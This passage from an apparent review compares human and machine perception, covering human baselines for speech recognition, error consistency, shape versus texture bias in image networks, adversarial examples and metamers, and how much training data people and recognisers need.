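In Huisman's test with Dutch children aged 7 to 11, parents and carers understood the children no better than other listeners did, despite their experience with children. They finished in under 18 minutes on average, compared with 24 minutes for the other listeners, so they may have traded accuracy for speed. Parents may also understand mainly their own children. The clips were short and gave little context, and children of that age already sound fairly adult, so experience may have helped less.

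In a companion thesis, *Human vs AI: Recognising Teenage Speech*, Singh (2026) asked ten male students aged 20 to 24 to transcribe 40 sentences from Dutch speakers aged 14 to 16. The six who regularly talked with teenagers made fewer errors, with an average WER of 16.6%, compared with 21.4% for the other four. Google Telephony, the commercial recogniser that Huisman also tested, had a WER of 12.8%, lower than any listener's.

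The evidence for Singh's conclusion that exposure to teenagers helps is thin. A standard t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.07, so a gap this large could fairly easily arise by chance with ten people. The gap also shrinks with fairer scoring. Dutch speakers shorten "mijn" (my) to "m'n" or "me", and the original scoring counts a listener who writes the wrong variant as having misheard. When Singh treated such variants as the same word, the listener groups' average error rates fell to 11.6% and 14.2%, and Google's fell to 7.0%. The p-value for the difference between the listener groups then rises to about 0.35.

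Knowing a particular speaker seems to matter far more than knowing a group. The Czech speaker's best assistant, for instance, made far fewer errors than strangers.

Listeners with no special experience also differ a good deal from one another. In Singh's group without exposure to teenagers, the rescored error rates ranged from 8.0% to 17.7%. A study with only a few listeners can easily get a high or low human baseline by chance.

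### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies a distinction from linguistics and psychology to these problems. Performance is what a person or system does on a test, and competence is the knowledge or capacity behind it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that things fall, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

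Something similar happens to adults on V*, one of the ten tests that Kang and colleagues used. It asks about small details in large photographs, and its creators reported a human accuracy of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants scored only 60.6% on a sample of 96 questions, even though they had unlimited time and guessing would average 50%. They saw the pictures at most 6.7 inches wide and couldn't zoom in, so many of the details were probably too small to see. V* and two similar tests made up only 30% of the material but about three quarters of the questions that people missed and strong models got right. Part of the models' lead in that study therefore comes from the limits of human eyesight at arm's length.

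A constraint can also hide what machines can do. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph that shows the cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy drops suddenly if the piece gets slightly smaller. The accuracy of networks tested on the same pieces fell only gradually, which suggested that networks recognised objects in a fundamentally different way. But the researchers had chosen the pieces by testing people. Firestone describes a later experiment that chose the pieces by testing a network, and the network's accuracy also dropped suddenly.

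Some networks label a meaningless pattern of stripes "crossword puzzle" with high confidence, but they must choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "stripes". Zhou and Firestone found that people given a similar list tended to choose the network's label more often than chance would predict. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much this agreement means, although its re-analysis still finds agreement above chance.

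Firestone doesn't explain away every machine failure. Nine convolutional networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another or touching it, but did little better than guessing at judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone thinks this difference from humans is probably deep, because people find the task trivial and the networks had trained on it. The difference may not extend to newer designs.

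This reasoning has limits, because someone who needs a transcript gains nothing from an ability that never appears in a recogniser's output. Anyone deciding whether to rely on people or machines needs to know how each performs under realistic conditions, even though competence matters for understanding how they differ.

### What is unfamiliar to a person, and which person to test

There is rarely a record of a person's experience, but there is a partial one for the ImageNet labellers, who had 13 example pictures for each category. About 5% of the errors behind the 5.1% error rate happened because those examples didn't show enough variety, which is much the same failure that researchers look for in machines. For example, if all 13 pictures of a Kelpie, a breed of dog, showed a black coat, the labeller could wrongly rule out a brown one.

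For most inputs, there is no record of what a person has seen or heard before. Huisman classed listeners as familiar with child speech if they were parents or carers, even if their children had grown up. A listener with no children who saw nieces and nephews every day would have counted as unfamiliar. Asking about hours of contact would help, but no questionnaire can recover everything a person has heard. Researchers can invent shapes or distortions that nobody has met, although even these may resemble something from ordinary life. Researchers can therefore usually only guess how unfamiliar an input is to a person.

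*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against what Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Measuring human performance by IBM's best transcriber, or by a majority vote, risks this because a machine could score below either and still do better than most people.

The best comparison for testing generalisation is probably an ordinary person who understands the task and has had no special exposure to the material. A birdwatcher naming birds has years of relevant training, much like a network tested on the categories it was trained on. Experts are still useful for showing how much information a picture or recording contains, and people used to the input, such as carers, show what experience can add. A hospital choosing between software and a radiologist should test radiologists. It is misleading to report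 any one of these scores as "human performance" without saying who was tested.

### What a fair comparison would require

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends giving people and machines matching test items, allowing for differences such as human fatigue and memory, and following normal practice in psychology, including running a pilot study, checking that participants are paying attention, and reporting how much individuals vary. Kang and colleagues add that people should normally see the question first and have as long as they like. People should also be able to zoom in on detailed pictures, or researchers should report that the screen limited their score.

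A test of generalisation should also use material that is new to both the machine and the people, so the testers need to know something about the machine's training data. Both sides should have the same chance to learn the labels or spelling rules, since otherwise the test partly measures knowledge of the answer format. The table shows whether each common flaw favours the machine or the people.

| Flaw | Side it favours |
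|---|---|
| People get only a glimpse or a single hearing | Machines |
| People can't enlarge fine details | Machines |
| People don't know the categories or transcription rules | Machines |
| Workers are hurried or distracted | Machines |
| The machine trained on the test's speakers or source | Machines |
| Researchers compare the best of many models with an average person | Machines |
| Researchers compare one model with the best person or a majority vote | People |
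| Researchers remove items that people couldn't make out | People |
| Researchers choose items because a machine failed on them | People |
| Only the people have long experience of the speaker or subject | People |
| Scoring counts spelling variants as errors | Whichever side spells more like the answer key |

A single study can have flaws on both sides, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Readers often can't tell which flaws a study has. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering, and 52 reported no human score at all. Another 28 gave a score without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The experiments may have been careful, but without these details nobody can repeat them under the same conditions.

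## Whether people and machines make the same mistakes

Suppose a person and a machine take the same fair test, and each names 80 of 100 pictures correctly. The person might fail on the 20 blurriest pictures, while the machine fails on 20 sharp ones in which the object is lying on its side. Their accuracy is equal, but they recognise objects in different ways, and the machine will do badly on overturned furniture. To find such differences, researchers have to look at which items each gets wrong.

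### Counting shared mistakes

The usual measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted from a statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ). Two observers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, they will still agree some of the time:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

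Error consistency is the agreement beyond that, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Error consistency is 1 when two observers fail on exactly the same items, about 0 when their mistakes are unrelated, and negative when each tends to fail where the other succeeds.

If two observers are each right on 80 of 100 pictures, chance alone would make them both right on 64 and both wrong on 4, for an expected agreement of 68%. If they actually agree on 76, then κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. They share 8 mistakes, twice as many as chance predicts, and each makes another 12 that the other avoids. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for two equally accurate observers, a κ of 0.25 is what would result if one copied a quarter of the other's results and worked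 independently the rest of the time.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On cue conflict pictures, which combine one object's shape with another's texture, κ between two people averaged 0.33. It was 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, and 0.08 between people and AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual areas, matched people's errors no better than ResNet-50 did. But κ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.71, so the two networks failed on largely the same pictures despite their quite different designs. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or cue conflict pictures.

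A low κ can also result from a difference in accuracy. If a person is right on 80% of pictures and a machine on 95%, then on at least 15% of pictures one must be right and the other wrong. Even if the person missed every picture the machine missed, κ would be only about 0.35. Klein and colleagues point out that many published comparisons have such mismatches in accuracy, while people tend to be about as accurate as one another, which raises κ between people. Part of the gap between human–human and human–machine agreement therefore comes from differences in accuracy.

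The measure is also noisy. Even with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the Tübingen study of 2021. Klein and colleagues reanalysed that study's data and found that people still agreed with one another more than with any model. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because every model's confidence interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On LAION-C, where the best models matched or beat the best people, error consistency ranged from 0 to 0.4.

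### Comparing mistakes at the same difficulty

Averaging over many distortions hides another problem. A strong blur may leave people guessing while a strong contrast change barely affects them, and when everyone is guessing, nobody's mistakes have much in common. Xu and colleagues therefore grade each condition by how much it lowers human accuracy. They use 14 of the 17 picture sets from the 2021 study and define a score

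Δ = (mean for distorted pictures − mean for undistorted pictures) / s,

where the means are people's accuracies on the logit scale and s is the standard deviation of their scores on undistorted pictures. A score near 0 means the distortion made no difference to people, and a large negative score means it made the task much harder. By this measure, a certain amount of blur can be as hard as a filter that keeps only fine detail, although the two pictures look nothing alike.

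The scores fall into four clusters, which Xu and colleagues call regimes.

| Regime | How people do | Models whose errors are most like people's |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | About as well as on undistorted pictures | Not ranked |
| Near-OOD | Moderately worse | Vision-language models and convolutional networks |
| Far-OOD | Much worse | Vision-language models and vision transformers |
| Extreme-OOD | No better than guessing | Not ranked |

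"OOD" here means hard for people, but not necessarily unfamiliar to them. Most people have often seen objects in very poor light and still find them hard to recognise.

The study covers 31 models and combines two measures. One is error consistency, which ignores what the wrong answers were. The other, misclassification agreement, looks only at pictures that both observers got wrong and asks how often they gave the same wrong answer, again allowing for chance. Xu and colleagues average the two and divide by the average for pairs of people:

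ρ = model–human agreement / human–human agreement.

A model with ρ = 1 would resemble people as closely as people resemble one another. No model came close in either regime.

When pictures are only mildly distorted (near-OOD), people tend to fail on the same ones and often give the same wrong answer, presumably because a mildly distorted picture can look like a particular wrong object. With heavier distortion, their mistakes differ more from person to person. Low contrast is an exception, because people very often fail on the same faint pictures but don't agree as much on what those pictures show.

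Convolutional networks make mistakes similar to people's on images that differ slightly from their training data (near-OOD images), but the similarity drops sharply beyond that. With heavy blur or pixel noise, their error consistency with people falls almost to zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that a mild distortion leaves both texture and shape visible. Both usually indicate the same answer, so a network that relies on texture can fail on the same pictures as a person who relies on shape. Once the distortion has destroyed the texture, the person can still use shape, but the network has lost the cue it relies on.

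Vision transformers show the opposite pattern. Their errors are the least human-like in the near-OOD regime, despite their high accuracy. The ceiling on κ may partly explain this too, because a model that is more accurate than people can't share many of their mistakes. The comparison between families also doesn't separate the effects of design from those of training data. The convolutional networks and most of the transformers were trained on ImageNet, while the vision-language models were trained on far larger web collections. The vision-language models in the study are versions of CLIP and a 2022 model called BLIP, so the rankings may not hold for the assistants people use in 2026.

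### Texture as a shortcut

A machine may fail differently from a person because it has learned a shortcut, like the toy network that told stars from moons by their position. Training doesn't discourage a shortcut that works on the training data. For photographs of objects, the best-studied candidate is texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports results for a network that can examine only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and can't learn how the patches fit together. It still included the right ImageNet category among its five best guesses 70% of the time, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A patch that small can show a cat's fur but not its outline, so a network can do this well on ImageNet without learning what a whole cat looks like.

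To see which cue networks actually use, the researchers made 1,280 cue conflict pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. People see a cat in a picture that combines a cat's shape with an elephant's skin texture, but most of these networks label it an elephant.

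The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate than one trained on the originals under almost every distortion in the study, though not under blur. The network could therefore learn to use shape, but training on the original photographs did little to encourage this. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones raised it to 76.7%.

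Later models rely more on shape, even without training on repainted pictures. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of vision-language models on the same pictures.

| Observer | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 96 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 22 |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures | 81 |
| CLIP, large vision transformer | about 60 |
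| Vision-language models choosing from a list | 53 to 74 |

The wording of the question also affected the shape bias. In one case, Gavrikov and colleagues moved it between 49% and 72% by changing the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. The model's image features evidently contained both shape and texture cues, and the prompt influenced which one determined the answer.

The only models known to have a human level of shape bias are image generators that researchers have turned into classifiers. Such a classifier tries each possible label and picks the one that best helps the generator reconstruct the picture. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that Google's Imagen, used this way, made the most human-like errors of any model up to then, ahead of ViT-22B. Its errors still matched people's substantially less than people's errors match each other's, so sharing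 people's preference for shape is not enough to reproduce their mistakes.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used language to guide the training of networks, which also made them rely less on texture and more on shape.

### Doubts about the texture experiment

The cue conflict test has become the standard measure of shape bias, but it has several weaknesses. It scores shape bias as a ratio, so a model that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model's score can also rise because it gets worse at identifying texture, without getting any better at shape.

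The pictures are often unclear. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people's agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. Networks that could answer with any ImageNet category, as they do in normal use, named the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. On a cleaner set that Kim and colleagues made, with separate pictures for shape and texture, the figures were 46% and 63%. The networks still did better on texture, but the gap was proportionally much smaller.

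Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that texture also filled the background of the original pictures, so the texture category took up more space than the shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports this objection, reporting that models' scores change when the background texture is removed. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to choose the shape.

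Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They showed 20 people and several networks ordinary photographs, photographs smoothed to reduce texture, and photographs cut into a grid of squares and shuffled. The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each observer kept after a 6-by-6 shuffle, which breaks up even small parts of an object.

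| Observer | Accuracy kept after the shuffle |
|---|---|
| People | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 65 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on smoothed pictures and 83% after a coarser 3-by-3 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that older networks depended mainly on local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel, and not on texture.

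This goes a little too far. The researchers' measurements show that smoothing left about half of the fine texture in place, so a network that relied on texture could still have done well. Shuffling also creates false edges between the squares, which may lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape. The safer conclusion is that older networks relied on local detail, whether surface texture or small parts, and that better training has reduced this reliance. The two ResNet-50 results are strong evidence that training matters, because both networks have the same basic design.

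### Inputs built to expose a difference

All of these tests use pictures that researchers chose or altered without looking for a particular network's weak spot. An adversarial example is the result of such a search. The attacker starts with a picture x that the network f labels correctly as y, and looks for a version x′ such that

D(x, x′) < ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where D is a measure of how much the picture has changed and ε is a small limit. If the attacker has access to the network, its own mathematics makes the search easy. The attacker calculates how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the loss bigger, and repeats. The result can look unchanged to a person and still get a completely different label.

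These pictures are worst cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often a network will fail in ordinary use, but they show that its answers depend on patterns people don't notice. The standard defence is to include such pictures in training, which helps but hasn't closed the gap with people. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and had people label pictures that fooled their best network. People were more accurate than the network under attack, but they weren't perfect. The attack sometimes altered a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted, so a perfect score is the wrong target for a machine on this test.

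The search also works in reverse. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, makes large, obvious changes that leave the network's answer alone:

D(x, x′) > ε and f(x′) = y.

The pictures turn into coloured noise while the network keeps giving the original label with almost complete confidence. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network stayed at 100% accuracy. A different network, trained separately, fell to 48.5% on the same pictures, so they still contain some usable information. Random noise of the same size lowered the second network's accuracy more, to about 15%. Borji tested only five people, in a pilot, so the evidence that people do worse than the attacked network is weak.

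More worryingly, methods that use low confidence to flag unfamiliar inputs detected none of these pictures. A method that compares the network's internal features with those of normal pictures detected all of them until Borji adapted the attack to evade it.

Model metamers are different inputs that produce nearly the same activity at one stage of a network. The name comes from the study of colour, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same. Feather and colleagues (2023) recorded the activity that a natural picture or sound produced at one stage, then adjusted a new input until it produced nearly the same activity there. The network gives both inputs the same label because everything it computes afterwards depends on that activity. People often couldn't recognise metamers made from the later stages at all, whether they were pictures or sounds.

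Other networks often couldn't recognise these metamers either. Similarly, Borji found that a second network kept the original label for only about 10% of his altered ImageNet photographs. This suggests that each network ignores some differences that the task doesn't require it to ignore, and that these vary between networks. They presumably vary much less between people, but nobody can test this in the same way, because constructing a metamer for a person would require reading off the activity of a whole brain.

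### Speaking rate

There are fewer item-by-item comparisons for speech, but people and speech recognisers do seem to make different mistakes. In the British listening test with noise, for example, people tended to write down fragments of what they had heard, while Whisper was more likely to fill the gaps with wrong words. The clearest experiment on why they differ is about timing.

*Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* began by measuring how the speed of a sentence affects which word listeners hear at its end. The researchers made a sound halfway between "pill" and "peel", put it after "I heard them say", and randomly sped up or slowed down each tenth of a second. They then averaged the versions that listeners heard as "peel" to find which changes in speed had led to that answer. Slow speech early in the sentence made the final vowel seem short,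 so listeners heard "pill", while slow speech just before the word had the opposite effect. The pattern was almost the same for native speakers of English, French, Mandarin and Japanese.

The researchers then built a speech synthesiser that slows down only around words with a long vowel, such as "peel". They tested it on 56 French speakers of English. In sentences with two difficult words, the listeners' error rate fell from 24.3% to 15.2%. Slowing down the whole sentence helped less, and in sentences with one difficult word it raised errors on short vowels from 16.9% to 29.7%.

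Whisper, by contrast, gained most from slowing everything. Slowing also changed its errors. At normal speed, 29% of them fell outside the pair of similar words, as when it transcribed "peel" as "peak" rather than "pill". With any of the three kinds of slowing, that share rose to 68–77%.

This result is too narrow to show a general difference between Whisper and people. Native English listeners barely responded to the timing changes when the speech was clear, and relied on timing only when noise or a badly synthesised vowel made the word ambiguous. The French listeners also chose from four written options, while Whisper could write anything, so the two could make different mistakes. The researchers suggest that Whisper might learn to use timing as people do if its training data included more changes of speed. Still, developers often use a recogniser to judge how clear synthetic speech is,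 and here Whisper would have picked the wrong version for these listeners.

### Whether a machine should fail like a person

Xu and colleagues argue that human-like errors make a system more trustworthy because people can anticipate them. A driver slows down in fog because she knows it is hard to see. If her car's vision system fails on a clear day because of an unusual paint pattern on a lorry, she has no reason to be on her guard. Unfamiliar errors can also be a sign that a system relies on a shortcut, which may stop working in a new hospital or city. This is the best reason to care about error consistency even when accuracy looks excellent.

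But a system can be reliable without making the same mistakes as people. In the extreme case, a machine that never makes a mistake has a κ of 0 with anyone who does. The cues people rely on, such as shape, aren't always the best ones either. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images depended most on colour, and that networks for satellite images relied more on texture than networks for everyday photographs did. Making such a system rely more on shape might make it more humanlike but less accurate.

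Different mistakes can be an advantage when a person and a machine check each other. If two observers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on only 4% of items. This rises to 8% at a κ of 0.25, and to 20% if they fail on exactly the same items. A clinic that asks for a third opinion whenever its doctor and its software disagree would miss far fewer errors if their mistakes were unrelated than if they were identical. This works only if the doctor decides before seeing the software's answer, because a doctor who defers to the software will repeat its mistakes. Because convolutional networks make very similar mistakes, adding a second one to check the first would catch fewer errors than a buyer might expect from its different design.

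## How much experience people and machines need, and how they adapt

Two listeners can transcribe a recording equally well, and even make the same mistakes, after very different amounts of practice. One argument is that any comparison of generalisation should account for this by measuring how accurate people and machines become with a given amount of experience. A child who understands a Scottish visitor without having heard a Scottish accent before has generalised beyond her experience. A recogniser trained on thousands of hours of Scottish speech may get the same words right, but Scottish accents were part of its training data.

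### Hours of speech

Researchers estimate how much speech a child hears by sampling some hours and multiplying. *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Moore, 2003) starts from a study of American families whose children heard between 600 and 2,100 words an hour. At 120 words a minute, Moore estimated that a typical two- or three-year-old hears about 800 hours of speech a year. Adding conversation, radio and television for later years, Moore estimated a total of roughly 1,000 hours by the age of two, 10,000 by ten and 150,000 by eighty.

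Families differ enormously. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) compares four studies of young children, allowing 0.4 seconds per word:

hours per year = words per year × 0.4 / 3,600.

Children in a group of poorer Spanish-speaking families in the United States heard about 3.3 million words a year, or 363 hours of speech, while children in a group of well-off English-speaking families heard 18.2 million, or 2,023 hours. Individual families ranged from 52 to 2,858 hours a year. If the two groups' rates held for ten years, the totals would be about 3,600 and 20,000 hours, one below Moore's figure and the other above it.

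The total also depends on which sounds count as input. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues recorded children in lowland Bolivia for *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population* (2024). Their estimate quadrupled when they counted overlapping and background voices as well as near, clear speech. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* (Räsänen and Kocharov, 2025) cites estimates from a few hours to several thousand hours a year, depending on what one thinks a child can learn from.

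Current speech recognisers train on far more speech. The first Whisper trained on 680,000 hours. According to *ConvexLLM* (2026), Whisper large-v3 trained on 1 million hours with loosely matched transcripts and another 4 million hours transcribed by software. Together, those 5 million hours equal about 570 years of nonstop speech. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes training on about 40 million hours, also with machine-made transcripts.

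Based on Moore's figure of 10,000 hours for a ten-year-old, Whisper large-v3 has had 500 times a child's experience and Qwen3-ASR 4,000 times. With the lower and higher group totals for a child, Whisper's multiple could be anywhere from 250 to 1,400. These comparisons slightly overstate the gap, because the machines handle many languages while most children learn one or two. But most of Qwen3-ASR's audio is in Chinese or English, so it had more than 10 million hours of at least one of them, over 1,000 times the child's total.

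Training a recogniser on 40 million hours of speech doesn't show that it needs that much. The *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recogniser trained on tens of millions of hours of web speech, which did better after its developers balanced the data and kept only half. Systems trained on roughly as much speech as a child hears are better evidence of how much machines need. Deep Speech 2, trained on about 12,000 hours of English, was much less accurate than people in real noise, and the version of Whisper trained on about 3,400 hours made three times as many errors as the same design trained on the full collection. Both systems learned from transcripts, which children don't have.

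Moore expected something like this. In one set of results from 2000, a recogniser's word error rate (WER) fell from 26.4% with 8 hours of training audio to 21.0% with 140, and each tenfold increase removed about the same number of percentage points. A line through those two results is

WER ≈ 21.0 − 4.3 · log₁₀(hours / 140).

Moore's estimate puts the machine error rate at about 13% after 10,000 hours of speech, the amount a ten-year-old has heard, and at zero only after about 10 million hours. Moore concluded that machines needed 100 to 1,000 times as much speech as people, and that developers should look for better methods instead of more recordings. The estimate has held up better than the advice, because developers found better methods but also collected millions of hours of speech, which helped a great deal.

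### Learning from a child's share of audio

Recognisers that learn from transcripts are poor models of a child. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) reviews models that learn from sound alone. One of them, STELA, was trained on 50 to 3,200 hours of English or French audiobooks to imitate a child's experience up to the age of three. It learns by prediction. One part of the network turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, and another part has to distinguish the list that came next from lists taken from other moments. Knowing which speech sounds tend to follow others helps with this task.

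To test such a model, researchers give it a recording of "bat" (A), one of "bit" (B) and a different recording of "bat" (X). The model passes if

d(A, X) < d(B, X),

where d is the distance between its internal representations of two recordings. STELA passed 75% of such tests after 50 hours of training and over 81% after 3,200. It was much worse at vocabulary. When the choice was between a real word and a made-up one, such as "camp" and "pamp", it rated the real word as more likely only 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

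The amount of audio a child hears is therefore enough to learn many of the sounds of a language without transcripts, but STELA learned words only weakly from it. The audiobooks it trained on are clearer than the speech in most homes, which should have helped. However, STELA had nothing to connect the words to, whereas a child often hears "ball" while looking at one. Räsänen also describes networks that learn by matching speech to pictures. After one of them trained on 111,400 spoken descriptions of photographs, its response to the speech matched its response to the picture most closely during words for things in the picture.

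Children may also become more efficient learners as they grow. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' reports to model the vocabularies of 1,841 children. In this model, the odds that a child says a particular word are proportional to t^κ, where t is the child's age. If κ is 1, children learn as much from each hour of speech as from the one before. Frank's estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. At the lower value, a child with a 1% chance of saying a word at 15 months has a 94% chance at 30 months, compared with 2% if κ were 1.

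Small language models that Frank trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had values of around 1. The study offers a possible reason why people need less data, but its models learned from text and it measured vocabulary, so it doesn't show that the same acceleration happens in recognising sounds.

### Counting the images a child has seen

If people become robust to distorted pictures through sheer experience, as image networks mostly do, young children should do badly and improve as they grow up. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested this on 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Some pictures had random black and white dots. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and then the child pointed to one of 16 icons.

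The 4- to 6-year-olds were less accurate than adults even on undistorted pictures, largely because of a few categories. They recognised 36% of the clocks, for instance, while adults recognised 97%. But distortion reduced accuracy by nearly the same proportion in both groups, and the children did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet. Children of all ages relied mainly on shape. They also tended to fail on the same noisy pictures as adults, with an average error consistency of 0.36 between age groups, compared with 0.13 between people and networks.

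The study included only three adults for each kind of picture, and it used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, which favours people. Not every visual skill develops this early. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* examines "two-tone" pictures, which are made of black and white patches and are hard to make out without a hint. Even with a hint, 4- and 5-year-olds often relied on local outlines. When asked to find a hat, many pointed to a hat-like shape in the wrong place.

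Huber and colleagues estimated how many images the children had seen by counting fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. They multiplied the seconds a child has been awake by the number of fixations per second, which rises from 2.56 in 4- to 6-year-olds to 3.42 in adults. This gives 779 million fixations for 13- to 15-year-olds. SWAG, a network that scored within two percentage points of that age group on distorted pictures, trained twice on 3.6 billion images, for a total of 7.2 billion.

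Several glances at the same kitchen hardly count as separate images, so the researchers also tried counting a new image every second, every eight seconds or every minute. The table compares SWAG with a 13- to 15-year-old using each of these counts. The ranges come from dividing the 779 million fixations by 2.56 and by 3.42. Following the researchers' advice, the first two rows use SWAG's total of 7.2 billion images, and the last two use its 3.6 billion different images.

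| A new image for the teenager every | Teenager's total (millions) | SWAG's images as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation | 779 | 9 |
| Second | 230–300 | 24–32 |
| Eight seconds | 28–38 | 95–130 |
| Minute | 4–5 | 710–950 |

SWAG needed more images than people by every way of counting, but the gap varies a hundredfold depending on an assumption that nobody can check. However, BiT-M, trained on 14 million different pictures, was about as robust as a 6- or 7-year-old and, by one way of counting, had seen no more images than a child of that age, although its training repeated each picture many times. All these networks date from 2022 or earlier.

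### Evolution and the other senses

The journal version of *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* points out that a child's experience differs from a set of images because children see continuous scenes, choose where to look and can pick things up. One study it cites found that a network trained with touch as well as vision was less affected by changes of viewpoint. Some networks have learned useful representations from video filmed by cameras on children's heads, but another study estimated that matching human object recognition this way would take millions of years of video.

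Evolution complicates the count further, because a newborn's brain is the product of millions of years of selection. One could regard those years as training and conclude that people have had far more of it than any network. There is a limit to what genes could pass on, though. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* calculates that about 5% of the human genome's 3.2 billion bases are specific to humans. At two bits per base, that is

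0.05 × 3.2 billion × 2 / 8 = 40 million bytes.

A network that recognises the sounds of a single language needed about 400 million at the time. Compression could narrow the difference, and much of hearing evolved before humans did and is encoded in the rest of the genome. Evolution could have supplied good ears and a good way of learning, which may be why people need so little experience, but nobody is born recognising Dutch, so each child has to learn it from experience.

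### Adapting to a new voice

People also adjust quickly to unfamiliar speech. Clarke and Garrett (2004), in *Rapid adaptation to foreign-accented English*, measured how fast native English speakers responded to a written word after hearing a sentence. Spanish and Chinese accents slowed them at first, but the delay shrank within a minute of listening.

Davis, Johnsrude and colleagues (2005), in *Lexical information drives perceptual learning of distorted speech*, used a harsher distortion called noise-vocoding. It keeps the changes in loudness within a few frequency bands and replaces everything else with noise, so speech sounds like a rasping whisper. Listeners understood almost none of the words at first and about 70% after 30 sentences, or a minute or two of speech. They learned faster when they knew the words of a distorted sentence as they heard it.

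A recogniser's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so someone has to adapt it to a new voice, most often by fine-tuning it on recordings of that voice with correct transcripts. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, Huber and Kernahan (2026) fine-tuned Whisper for one person with dysarthria, a disorder in which nervous system damage makes speech slower, softer and less clear. They collected 92 hours of the person reading aloud. The table gives WER in percent.

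| Recordings used for fine-tuning | Reading aloud | Speech from the app |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 hours | 15.8 | not given |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7 | 16.1 |
| All, including corrections from the app | 9.7 | 7.8 |

Most of the improvement on read speech came from the first 1.4 hours of training material. The last row also illustrates adaptation during use. The speaker used the recogniser in a phone app and corrected its mistakes, which produced another 8.8 hours of training material. Errors fell by half on speech from the app, but by only a tenth on read speech. The last version was also trained on many more hours of read speech, but the pattern suggests that the recogniser learned something from the corrections that it could not have learned from read speech alone.

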